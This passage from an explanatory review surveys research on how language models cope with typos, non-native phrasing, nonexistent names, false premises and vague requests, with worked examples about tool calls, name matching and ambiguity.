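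Breaking up words is not always harmful either. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, text in which characters had been replaced by others of similar shape, as happens in scanning errors. These errors fragmented the words more than any typo did, but accuracy on maths stayed at 91% to 93%, against 95% for clean text. Letter swaps reduced it to 79%. Sound-alike words, which speech recognition often produces, did no harm. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model has seen the fragments from scanning errors before and can interpret them. Another possible explanation is that an "O" in place of a zero is easier to correct than two swapped digits. Repeating the letter swaps while leaving the numbers unchanged would show which explanation is right.

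### Realistic typos and the size of the model

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It leaves out letters, hits neighbouring keys, and swaps letters only when different hands type them. It puts more typos in long words and towards the middle or end of a word. It leaves numbers unchanged, both digits and words like "three" or "hundred", so that the results don't reflect altered values. English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors.

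The losses were much smaller than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. With 10% of words altered, the instruction-following versions of nine open models lost an average of 4% to 10% of their score across five tasks. On maths problems, Qwen models fell from about 40% to 27% when 70% of the words had typos. Zhu and colleagues' four models fell from an average of 69% on clean maths problems to 11% when 30% of the words had letter swaps. The models, languages and prompts differ, but the size of the gap suggests that typos in numbers account for much of the damage.

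The kind of typo matters too. Gemma-3-4B scored 43% on maths with realistic typos in 40% of the words and 26% with the same amount of random ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is because realistic typos also occur in training text. The effect also varied by language. With typos in 10% of the words, Gemma's average score rose slightly in English but fell by about 11% in Bengali and 12% in Russian.

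The studies disagree about whether larger models cope better:

| Study | Models | Finding on size |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuji and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Larger models hold up better. With one typo, Gemma 2 scored 86%, 93% and 95% at 2, 9 and 27 billion |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, 1 to 13 billion | Losses shrink with size in Gemma (9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7%) and OLMo, but not in Qwen (5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7%) |
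| Zhu and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion, and GPT-5.4 | The 70-billion model lost less than the small ones, but GPT-5.4 still lost 9.3 points to keyboard noise |

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear relation between a model's size and how well it handles typos. They put typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions, and tested twelve models of up to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest model, had the biggest drop on a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories, nearly 10%, while some much smaller models improved slightly. On a harder version of a general knowledge test, two small Gemma models scored higher with the errors than without them. The researchers suspect that training data matters more than size, since Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few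 typos.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compares. Kodavali and Singh compare models from different companies, which differ in training as well as size. Tsuji and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mostly compare models within one family, where larger models usually do better. Starting accuracy matters too, because a weak model that is already close to guessing has few correct answers to lose and can gain a few by luck. Tsuji and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model only on questions it could answer, so their comparison is cleaner, though the task was very simple. Size probably helps within a family, but even the largest models in these tests lost accuracy.

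In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) considered people who go to court without a lawyer, who may depend on how well models handle typos. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, put a typo into every fourth, third or second word, and gave them to three small OpenAI models. All three generally did worse, and their ranking changed, so the best model on clean questions may be a poor choice for someone who types badly. One model began several answers by noting that there was probably a typo. Testing three small models from one company shows little about the effect of model size, and Lou and Shin present the experiment only as an illustration.

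In their sample question, which is about real estate, the program turned "please select" into "lease select" and "on demand of" into "no demand fo". Both "lease" and "no" are real words, and "lease" even suits the subject, but the rest of the sentence makes it obvious that "lease select" should be "please select".

### Grammar, punctuation and style

Grammar mistakes generally do less harm than typos. Wang, Wei and colleagues inserted both into 1,000 exam questions. Mistral-7B answered 50.4% of the clean questions correctly. With grammar mistakes it scored between 47.5% and 49.1% and showed no steady decline as the share of affected words rose from 7% to 22%. With typos its score dropped from 48.8% to 42.4% as the share rose from 5% to 35%. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text, which contains plenty of bad grammar. Bad grammar also leaves most words whole,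 so the tokens stay familiar. One of the study's altered questions, "From whom Darwin got the concept of Earth's old age?", is still easy to understand.

The number of mistakes in a sentence is a poor predictor of the harm they do. Suppose a user has a plumber called Sam and a neighbour called Ana, and wants to write "Email Sam the plumber and Ana that the tap is leaking."

| What the user types | Who gets the email | What it tells them | Can the model notice? |
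|---|---|---|---|
| "Emial Sam the plumer and Ana that tap leaking" | Sam and Ana | The tap is leaking | Yes, and it can fix everything silently |
| "Email Sam, the plumber and Ana that the tap is leaking" | Sam, a plumber and Ana | The tap is leaking | Only if the contact list shows that Sam is the plumber |
| "Email Sam the plumber and Ana that the tap was leaking" | Sam and Ana | The tap leaked, and may have stopped | No |
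| "Email Pam the plumber and Ana that the tap is leaking" | Pam and Ana | The tap is leaking | Only if no plumber called Pam is in the contact list |

The model can follow the first version without asking a question, even though it has four mistakes. Each of the others has only one mistake and is still a grammatical sentence. A comma adds a recipient, and the wrong tense could lead the plumber not to come. Someone still learning English tenses could easily write "was" for "is".

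Punctuation and spacing in a prompt can also make a model answer in a form that a program can't read. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, found that an extra space after "Answer:" cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on multiple-choice questions from 62% to 34%, and Gemma 3 1B's from 43% to 0%. A score of zero is worse than guessing, so Gemma was almost certainly writing its answers in a form that the exact-match scoring didn't accept. Its score returned to over 40% when Yao and colleagues restricted the output to the allowed answers and told the model what they were. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood anything, but a program that needs a single letter would still fail.

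Second-language writers make many such mistakes at once, and they also choose words and arrange their points differently. *Native Design Bias* (2024) collected over 12,000 prompts from native and non-native English speakers, and reports that models often answered the non-native speakers less accurately when the prompts had the same message. The gap was wider between native speakers from the US, the UK or Canada and all other speakers, native or not.

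Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied which features of a user's writing affect the answer. They started from about 174,000 real prompts asking for help with writing, produced 190,911 variants, and tested 34 open models. The models did not carry misspellings over into their answers, but they did mirror the user's vocabulary and rhetoric. Answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent. Someone who asks for a cover letter because they don't write English well therefore tends to get a worse one, and a spellchecker wouldn't help.

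*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) used a language model to imitate beginners who spell English as it sounds to them. The imitation of a Polish speaker begins "Translejt de following lajn". Errors made by a model are easy to produce and control, but it is uncertain how closely they match what real learners write.

The form of a message can also change answers to questions with no single correct answer. In the thesis *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) asked three models for film recommendations, and for ratings of how appropriate it would be to share certain information in a school or university. He then repeated each request with typos, in a non-standard dialect, or with grammatical features from a catalogue of the world's varieties of English. The grammatical changes had little effect. Typos and dialect moved the recommendations towards highly rated, generic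 films, and made the privacy ratings more restrictive. The thesis also cites earlier work by Ryan and colleagues, who found that training models to suit human preferences made them better overall at recognizing what a speaker in a dialogue intends, but widened the gap between US English and Nigerian or Indian English from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

In medicine such a shift could affect treatment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to patient descriptions when the patient's gender, the style or the format is changed but the clinical content is meant to stay the same. When only gender or style differed, the models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did. Style may carry clinical information, since a patient who sounds frightened may be in more pain. But the clinicians saw the same descriptions and mostly set such differences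 aside, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models overreacted.

### Repairing the text first

Typos can be corrected before the text reaches the model, most simply with a spellchecker that replaces every unknown word with the nearest common one. Mu and colleagues tested one that considers words up to two letter changes away and ignores context. On questions with scrambled or replaced letters, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 56.9% to 61.6% on commonsense questions. On another arithmetic set it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, which Mu and colleagues attributed to wrong corrections of important words.

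A language model can use context when it corrects a question. Mu and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of faulty and correct questions, had it write an instruction for correcting such errors, and used that instruction to clean each question before answering. On the question set where the spellchecker had lowered accuracy, this step alone raised it to 94.7%, above the spellchecker's result and close to the 95.7% for clean questions. A second step, which improved the instructions for answering, raised accuracy to 95.3%. Telling the model to correct and answer in a single step gave 83.7%, lower than with no correction. The full method used between 1.7 and 3 times as many tokens per question. GPT-4o had also generated the errors in the test questions, so the correction instruction was written for the same kind of mistake it was tested on.

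Zhu and colleagues, who tried each remedy with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions per condition, got much worse results. Spellchecking recovered 3 of the 10 answers lost to keyboard noise on BoolQ and 2 of 16 on maths, but after letter swaps it slightly lowered accuracy on both. A warning in the prompt that the text might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four conditions. When the model rewrote its own input, it recovered half of the loss from keyboard noise on maths, but its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it had rewritten the passage that the question was about. Using a larger model to rewrite the input solved the problem for keyboard noise on BoolQ but recovered nothing in the other three conditions.

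Rewriting can also spoil correct text. Wang, Wei and colleagues had three models each correct questions before Mistral-7B answered them. ChatGPT-3.5's corrections helped with almost every kind of error and did no harm to clean questions. Mistral's own corrections lowered its accuracy on clean questions by 3.8 points, and Llama-2's corrections lowered it by 5.3. In one case, Llama-2 received a question about how moving a factory from the United States to Brazil would affect the two economies, and returned only a statement that the firm had moved the factory.

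This loss matters because many messages need no correction. Mistral gained at most 3 points from correcting typos in its own input. If 40% of messages contained typos and all of them gained 3 points, the average would rise by 1.2 points, but the loss on the other 60% would lower it by about 2.3, so using a weak corrector would be worse than using none. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would correct text much better, but it would also have less need for corrected input.

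A better corrector doesn't help much with names and numbers. A spellchecker misses real-word errors such as "Burton Street" for Barton Street. A corrector can also change a name that was right, for example by turning the restaurant name "Nopi", which most dictionaries lack, into "nope". Zhu and colleagues built a detector that identified damaged words by how rare, surprising and fragmented they were. It worked fairly well, but the repairs restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and accuracy didn't improve reliably in any of eight tests. Detectors of this sort can't find a changed number, because 84 looks as normal as 48.

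Whenever a program acts on a request, correcting a misspelled name can hide the error. A fragment like "Martn's" is visibly wrong, but once a corrector has replaced it with "Martin's" or "Marden's", the parser receives an ordinary name, with no sign of an error that could prompt a question. A safer design would correct ordinary words, leave names and numbers alone, and pass the original text to the parser along with the corrected text.

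### Typos in requests that call tools

Nearly all of these experiments use exam questions, maths problems and similar tests. In the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Lou and Shin, the questions contained typos but the instructions did not. Typos in the instructions matter more for instruction parsing.

*Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (2023) tests field filling on requests with typos, speech recognition errors and paraphrases. It uses only 30 requests of each type, so a single request shifts the result by more than 3 points. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) uses sound-alike errors in commands to a voice assistant. "Review all alarms" becomes "review aul alarms", which is harmless. "When is the event going to start" becomes "wynn is the event going to start", and since Wynn is a name, a parser might put it in a field for a person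 or a place.

For agents that call tools, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes misspelled requests such as "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'". A judge rates whether the typos leave the correct tool call unchanged, and this example gets the top score. This is a sensible way to ensure that a wrong call is the model's fault, but the more strictly a benchmark applies it, the fewer typos remain that change a name or an amount. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters requests by rewording them, making details vague, adding distractions or introducing contradictions. One request starts "I need to get from hotel to expo using metro", which drops the articles, as many second-language writers do. The correct response is to call the route-planning tool.

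The results from question answering suggest that a model will usually choose the right tool despite typos. "Phamracy" resembles only one of the few places a route planner covers, and the rest of the request usually points the same way. Filling in the fields is probably less reliable, because short requests give the model less context for correcting errors, and most fields hold information that appears only once, such as a name, date or amount. If a typo turns one of these into another valid value and the model copies it, a test that compares the fields with the typed text will still record a success.

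Testing this would take a few hundred real requests whose intended fields are known. Researchers would put one typo in each request, in a verb or ordinary noun in some, a name in others, and a number in the rest. They would score the model's fields against the intended ones and separately record whether the model mentioned the typo or asked about it. Of the existing tests, Mis-prompt comes closest to measuring whether the model does either.

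## Requests that mention things that do not exist

A typo in a name can make a request refer to something that does not exist. People also ask about things they misremember, products a shop has stopped selling and things someone else made up. These requests often have no spelling or grammar errors that would reveal the problem.

The model should check different things depending on what is missing. A user may ask a chatbot to explain a raised level of serum neurostatin, a test that doesn't exist anywhere because medical researchers invented it for an experiment. A shopper may ask a supermarket's assistant for a real oat milk that the supermarket doesn't stock. A pupil may ask when Thomas Edison won the Nobel Prize for Literature, which falsely assumes that he won it.

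### What a lookup can settle

The oat milk is the easiest of these to check, because a product that isn't on the stock list can't go in the basket, even if other shops sell it. Database columns, the tools an agent can call, and the packages (ready-made pieces of software) on npm, the public registry for JavaScript programmers, can also be checked against a complete list.

Checking whether a cited source exists requires a lookup that works. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, checked the citations in 500 answers that five models gave to questions about orthodontics. They recorded each citation as found, not found, or not assessed because the database request had failed. Researchers often count every unconfirmed citation as a hallucination, meaning invented content that the model presents as fact. Under that rule, 78 of the answers would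 be counted as containing hallucinations only because a lookup had failed.

There is no complete list of everything that exists, so the closest substitute is to search a very large body of text. Jung and Gonen (2026) did this in *PhantomBench* to build a test set of 62,411 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones into names such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", searched 3.4 billion documents for each in four styles of capitalization, and kept only those with no match. They call this a reasonable proxy for nonexistence, which seems fair for a benchmark, although a real village festival advertised only on paper would also have no match.

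Specialized indexes have gaps too. The two databases that Allaf and Ozcan used don't reliably cover preprints, books or clinical guidelines, so the researchers don't automatically treat a missing citation as invented. But when they checked 143 DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) by hand, none were registered. Absence from a good index is strong evidence that something doesn't exist if the index covers that kind of thing.

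Looking up the name doesn't expose a false premise about Edison, because the search finds him. The system has to check the claim about him, which the user may only have implied.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model that can't look up a name has only what it learned in training. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many directions that often match recognizable concepts. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

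Across all four types, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally refused. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost all of them, and removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The directions seem to work partly through attention. The unknown-name direction made later parts of the model attend less to the name, where they would normally pick up facts. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

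Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a related mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the model something. Features that represent familiar people and topics suppress this group, and the model then answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

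This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Both studies found a signal for whether a name is familiar to the model, not whether the thing it names exists. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name directions were more active on these real titles too, so they do little to distinguish a new song from an invented one.

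A familiar name in a request can also mislead a model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. The model's "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because it recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

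### Invented tests and software packages

In 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading chatbots. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how the chatbots confidently explained conditions that don't exist. HealthDay's *ai chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports 300 such queries, with invented details such as a "cardiac spiral sign". The six models went along with the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025).

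The researchers then added one line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, said this cut errors by nearly half. Even the best model, GPT-4o, still elaborated on the invented details in 23% of cases, down from 53% without the warning. Because every case contained something invented, the experiment could not test whether the warning also made the chatbots doubt real diseases.

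Newer models have the same weakness. Allaf and Ozcan put an invented element in 45 of their 100 questions and tested models on them in May and June 2026 without a search tool. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its answers to those 45 questions, and Llama 3.3 70B in 8.9%. Of all answers to questions with an invented element, 26.7% could have changed a patient's treatment for the worse, compared with 1.8% of answers to the other questions. The scoring exaggerates this difference, because an answer could count as describing a made-up treatment only if the question contained something made up.

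The wording of a request strongly affects whether a model treats an invented name as real. Jung and Gonen tested their invented names on six open models, using several wordings. The models wrongly treated the names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, which assumes that the thing exists. A model may therefore be able to say that a name is invented and still define it for a user who doesn't ask whether it exists.

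Requests that mention nonexistent things are a problem for agents, because a command nearly always presupposes that its object exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Phrasing a task as routine work rather than as a question raised the rate of invented answers by 21 percentage points. One request mentioned a deadline and an npm package that doesn't exist, "dotenv-vault-lite". Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real, and the largest of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied installation steps, configuration options and a security tip.

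Larger models invented fewer answers, but the improvement was much greater for impossible tasks than for nonexistent things. On requests that contradicted themselves or violated a theorem, the rate of invented answers fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. On requests that mentioned nonexistent packages and features, it fell from 88% to 61%. This difference is plausible because reasoning can reveal a contradiction but not which packages are on npm today.

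Models noticed the misspelled name of a real package 86% of the time, but they invented details for a well-formed fictional name 94% of the time. The work on familiarity suggests that this is because a misspelling like "Michael Joordan" breaks a familiar pattern, while a fictional name like "dotenv-vault-lite" consists of familiar parts, including the name of a real package. This is a guess, since neither interpretability study tested package names.

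When a model invents a package, it can waste a programmer's time and also create a security risk. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, so that anyone who follows the model's instructions installs that code. Checking the registry would reveal that the package doesn't exist, but only if the attacker hasn't registered the name yet.

### False claims about real things

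When a request attaches a false claim to a real thing, the model may change its answer to fit the claim. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a user asks about Ortegal, a Spanish district with four municipalities. The user says it has three, names one, and asks for the other two. GPT-4o accepted the wrong number, and one of the names it gave was also wrong. When told to check the question for mistakes first, it corrected the number and listed the remaining three municipalities.

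Stronger models still miss many false premises. *RPCBench* (2026) tests requests for recommendations that rest on a flawed premise. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, detected the flaw 51.5% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, detected it 60.0% of the time. Detection was the main difficulty, since most models could locate a flaw and choose a sensible way to respond once they had detected it.

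Models are less likely to challenge a false claim when the user is more insistent. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) phrased each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. With reasoning turned on, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

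Reasoning helped only modestly, and sometimes by making a model more sceptical of true and false claims alike. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before going on to support the claim.

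Small models that run on a phone or laptop can be much worse at handling false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one such model, already in public use, answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions as if nothing were wrong. It refused only one of 150 answerable questions. A comparable Gemma model did 43 points better on the false-premise questions, so small size alone doesn't explain the weakness.

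### Missing columns, tools and objects

A database can catch some requests that mention things that do not exist, but not all of them. Suppose a manager asks which customers were happiest last year, and the database records orders, dates and prices but no ratings. If the model writes a query that uses a "rating" column, the database returns an error, and the model can see what is wrong. If the model instead writes a valid query on the wrong column, such as one that ranks customers by number of orders, the result is riskier because the query runs and the manager gets a list of frequent buyers labelled as happy customers.

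Querying a database for a value it doesn't contain causes no error. If a manager asks how many orders a customer called Hanser placed, and nobody of that name is in the database, the query returns 0. The correct reply is that there is no such customer, but "Hanser placed no orders" looks equally reasonable. A program should therefore search for the name separately before it reports a zero.

Wang, Shi and colleagues warn that a model may pick a tool at random when none of the available ones fits a request. Their prompt tells the model to say that it can't solve the request because of the limits of its toolset. A more useful refusal would name the missing ability, for example "I can look up train times but I can't buy tickets", so that the user knows which part to do alone.

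It is harder to confirm that a physical object doesn't exist, because a robot has no list of everything in a kitchen. If someone asks for the blue mug and the robot's camera doesn't show one, the mug may be in the dishwasher. The robot can report where it has looked, which is more useful than saying there is no mug.

### Choosing a reply

Once a lookup has failed, or the model doesn't recognize a name, it can respond in several ways.

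| Reply | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Invent details | Explaining what serum neurostatin measures | Only when the user has asked for fiction |
| Silently use the nearest match | Importing the Python package "requests" when the user typed "reqeusts" | There is one plausible match, and a wrong guess is easy to see and undo |
| Suggest a match | "I can't find Hanser. Did you mean Hansen?" | One or a few matches are close, and a wrong guess would matter |
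| Report that it wasn't found | "I can't find a test called serum neurostatin" | Nothing is close |
| Ask for another detail | "What is the patient's date of birth?" | There are many close matches, or the user shouldn't see them |

A substitution is a helpful correction if the user would agree that it is what they meant, and harmful if they would not. Dasu and colleagues count a reply as correct if it fixes a misspelled package name and uses the real package. They count it as a hallucination if the model solves a different task or drops a requirement without saying so.

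For example, a receptionist at a dental clinic might type "Cancel Hanser's appointment on Tuesday" when the clinic has no patient called Hanser. An exact search returns nothing, so the program compares the typed name with every surname on file by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one word into the other.

| Surname on file | Changes needed | Edit distance from "Hanser" |
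|---|---|---|
| Hansen | r to n | 1 |
| Hauser | n to u | 1 |
| Hanley | s to l, r to y | 2 |

Suppose a user asks a model to cancel an appointment under a name that is not in the records, and Hansen and Hauser are equally close matches. Many search tools return only the top result and may break a tie by something irrelevant, such as alphabetical order. The model would then receive Hansen's record, with no sign that Hauser's was just as close, and would cancel the wrong appointment in perhaps half of such cases. The search tool should return both names and mark them as inexact matches.

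The word "Tuesday" may show which patient the user means. If Hansen has an appointment on Tuesday at 10:00 and Hauser has none that day, Hansen is much more likely. A cancellation affects someone who isn't in the conversation, so the model should still check: "I have no patient called Hanser. Hansen has an appointment on Tuesday at 10:00. Shall I cancel that one?" If both have appointments on Tuesday, the model should list both with their times. If neither does, the day may be wrong too, or Hanser may be a new patient whose record hasn't reached the system. In that case the model should ask for another detail instead of offering only the two names.

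If the receptionist had only wanted to see the appointment, the program could open Hansen's record with a visible note about the spelling, since the record is easy to close if it's the wrong one. If the message came from a patient on the clinic's website, the program shouldn't suggest names, because that would reveal who else goes to the clinic.

### Denying something real

A model that flags every unfamiliar name as possibly nonexistent will also flag real ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false premises and also scored them on ordinary questions. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. Asking the model to answer, with no mention of premises, gave the worst or nearly the worst results on false premises and the best on true ones.

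They traced the problem to fact-checking. When they gave models a list of premises and asked whether each was true, the models strongly tended to answer "false". The results for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, were as follows.

| Premises about | Evidence available | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | None | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer | Web search | 96% | 31% |
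| People, places and works in Wikidata, an open database | None | 92% | 74% |
| People, places and works in Wikidata | Web search | 94% | 76% |

The share of a checker's objections that are wrong depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. Suppose each question has one premise to check and the Wikidata rates with web search apply. The checker would then object to 12 of the 13 false premises and about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be wrong. At the rates for the cancer questions, it would object to about 60 true premises. These figures are rough because the sample is small and the benchmark questions may be harder to verify than everyday ones.

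The researchers combine the two kinds of question into one expected score:

score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T,

where F is the average score on questions with a false premise and T the average on the rest. Dividing 0.87 by 0.13 gives about 6.7, so a method has to gain nearly seven points on false premises for every point it loses on true ones. By this measure, answering directly beat every special method. But the formula treats both errors as equally costly, and they often aren't. A needless doubt about a film title annoys the user, while confident dosing advice for an invented drug could injure someone. In medicine a system might reasonably accept more false alarms, although a patient with a real but rare disease could come to harm if a chatbot denied that it existed.

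The trade-off may also ease as models improve. *IRB* (2026) includes questions made false by swapping a name or other detail. In three of the four groups of these questions, GPT-4.1 scored between 0 and 3.4 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored between 36.5 and 85.2. In the fourth, GPT-4.1 scored 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.2. On the matching groups of valid questions, GPT-5 never scored more than 3.3 points below GPT-4.1, and in one group it scored 19 points above.

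Models in Dasu and colleagues' tests wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled, but this low rate may not hold for obscure names. The real packages in those requests were replacements chosen to do the same job as the invented ones, and were probably well known. Models are most likely to wrongly deny the existence of things that their training data barely covers, such as a package published last week, a restaurant that has just opened or a very rare disease. A test of wrongful denial would need many of these.

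Until models can tell new things from invented ones, they can limit the damage by saying they can't find something, rather than that it doesn't exist. "I can't find this package on npm" is true even if someone publishes the package an hour later, and the programmer learns what to check. A programmer who has just published the package will know that "This package doesn't exist" is false.

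## Vague and ambiguous requests

A request can be free of typos, mention only real things and still leave open what the user wants. Suppose people type these messages to a hairdresser's booking assistant:

| Message | What it leaves open | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a haircut" | The day and the time | Underspecified |
| "Book me a haircut soon" | How late still counts as soon | Vague |
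| "Book me a haircut with Alex on Friday" | Which Alex, if two stylists have that name | Ambiguous |

One message can have several of these gaps, and the last two examples also lack an hour. A program can catch a missing time because the field is empty, but it will accept a guess about when "soon" is or who "Alex" is.

### Counting the possible results

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, define ambiguity by the results a request allows. For a request q, they write A(q) for the set of valid solutions, meaning every result that fits the request as worded. The request is ambiguous if

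|A(q)| > 1,

that is, if the set has at least two members. The user wants only one of them. To reach it, the user has to add some preferences, P = {p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ}, which together leave exactly one solution. The set of preferences must be minimal, so that dropping any one of them makes the request ambiguous again. Each preference must also settle a separate point, although one may depend on another.

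Their example turns on the word "seniority", which could refer to age, to rank or to the date someone joined the company. Suppose a manager asks "How did our senior staff perform?" and the sensible options are these:

| What "senior" refers to | Possible cut-offs | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50, 55 or 60 | 3 |
| Rank | Manager and above, or director and above | 2 |
| Joining date | At least 5 or at least 10 years ago | 2 |

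That makes seven readings of "senior". If "perform" could mean either the latest review score or the average of the last three, the request has 7 × 2 = 14 readings. The manager can reduce these to one by stating three preferences. "The latest review" leaves seven, "by age" leaves three, and "over 55" leaves one. Asking about the cut-off makes sense only after the manager has chosen age, which is why the definition lets one preference depend on another.

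The definition treats readings as different only if they produce different results. If the company's directors happen to be exactly its employees over 55, those two readings produce the same list and count as one. The same sentence can therefore be ambiguous at one company and clear at another, so a model may have to look at the data before it can tell whether it needs to ask what the user meant.

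The definition also covers all three haircut messages, since each allows more than one booking. If the message gives no time, any free slot in the diary is possible. "Soon" allows a run of neighbouring slots with no clear end, so a slightly wrong guess usually does little harm. If two stylists are called Alex, the possible bookings differ more, and a wrong guess books the wrong person. Dutta and colleagues allow for sets of unlimited size by including in P only what the user cares about. Any reasonable choice will do for everything else, so someone who is free all week has less to specify.

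The weak point of such a count is that someone has to decide which readings are sensible, and the 14 above would change if the table allowed a cut-off of 65. Published counts vary partly for the same reason. Dutta and colleagues count 3.2 readings per question in AmbigQA, a collection of questions that many of these studies use. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, count 4.3 per ambiguous question in a sample from the same collection. Across Dutta and colleagues' three test sets, an average of only 1.2 to 1.6 preferences settles what a user means. One well-chosen question would therefore often be enough on these benchmarks, though a request like the manager's needs more.

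### Turning "I am in a hurry" into a number

Programs often need a number where a person has used a vague word. LLMAP, the route planner described earlier, needs a quality weight and a distance weight that add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues note that "I am in a hurry" could mean a distance weight anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

The models' estimates, plotted against the true weights behind the 1,000 test requests, formed a staircase instead of the straight line that perfect estimates would form. The estimates were about the same for all true weights from 0 to 0.3, clustered around 0.5 for weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and were again about the same for weights from 0.7 to 1. The models could distinguish little more than weak preferences from strong ones.

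In one example the true quality weight was 0.9, and the request was for the planner to prioritize places with high ratings because they were more important today. Of the ten models that returned usable output with a plain prompt, seven wrote 0.7, one wrote 0.75 and two wrote 0.8.

The models are only partly to blame. The test requests don't state the weights as numbers, so a human reader couldn't recover the 0.9 either, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test this with people. But the models could have made a better guess than their usual 0.7. If the requests for 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 all sound alike, always answering 0.7 gives an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.1 for always answering 0.8 or 0.9.

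Whether this matters depends on the map. For example, a user in a hurry might need a pharmacy. In simplified form, LLMAP's score is the quality weight times quality, minus the distance weight times travel time, with quality and travel time scaled from 0 to 1. Pharmacy A has a quality of 0.9 and a travel time of 0.4. Pharmacy B is worse but closer, with a quality of 0.5 and a travel time of 0.3.

| Distance weight | Score of A | Score of B | Planner's choice |
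|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.06 | A |
| 0.8 | −0.14 | −0.14 | Tie |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.22 | B |

Weights at both ends of the range fit "I am in a hurry", but they lead to different pharmacies. If pharmacy A were also the closer one, every weight would lead to A and the vagueness would do no harm. The planner could check this by running once with each end of the range, and would need to ask the user only if the routes differed.

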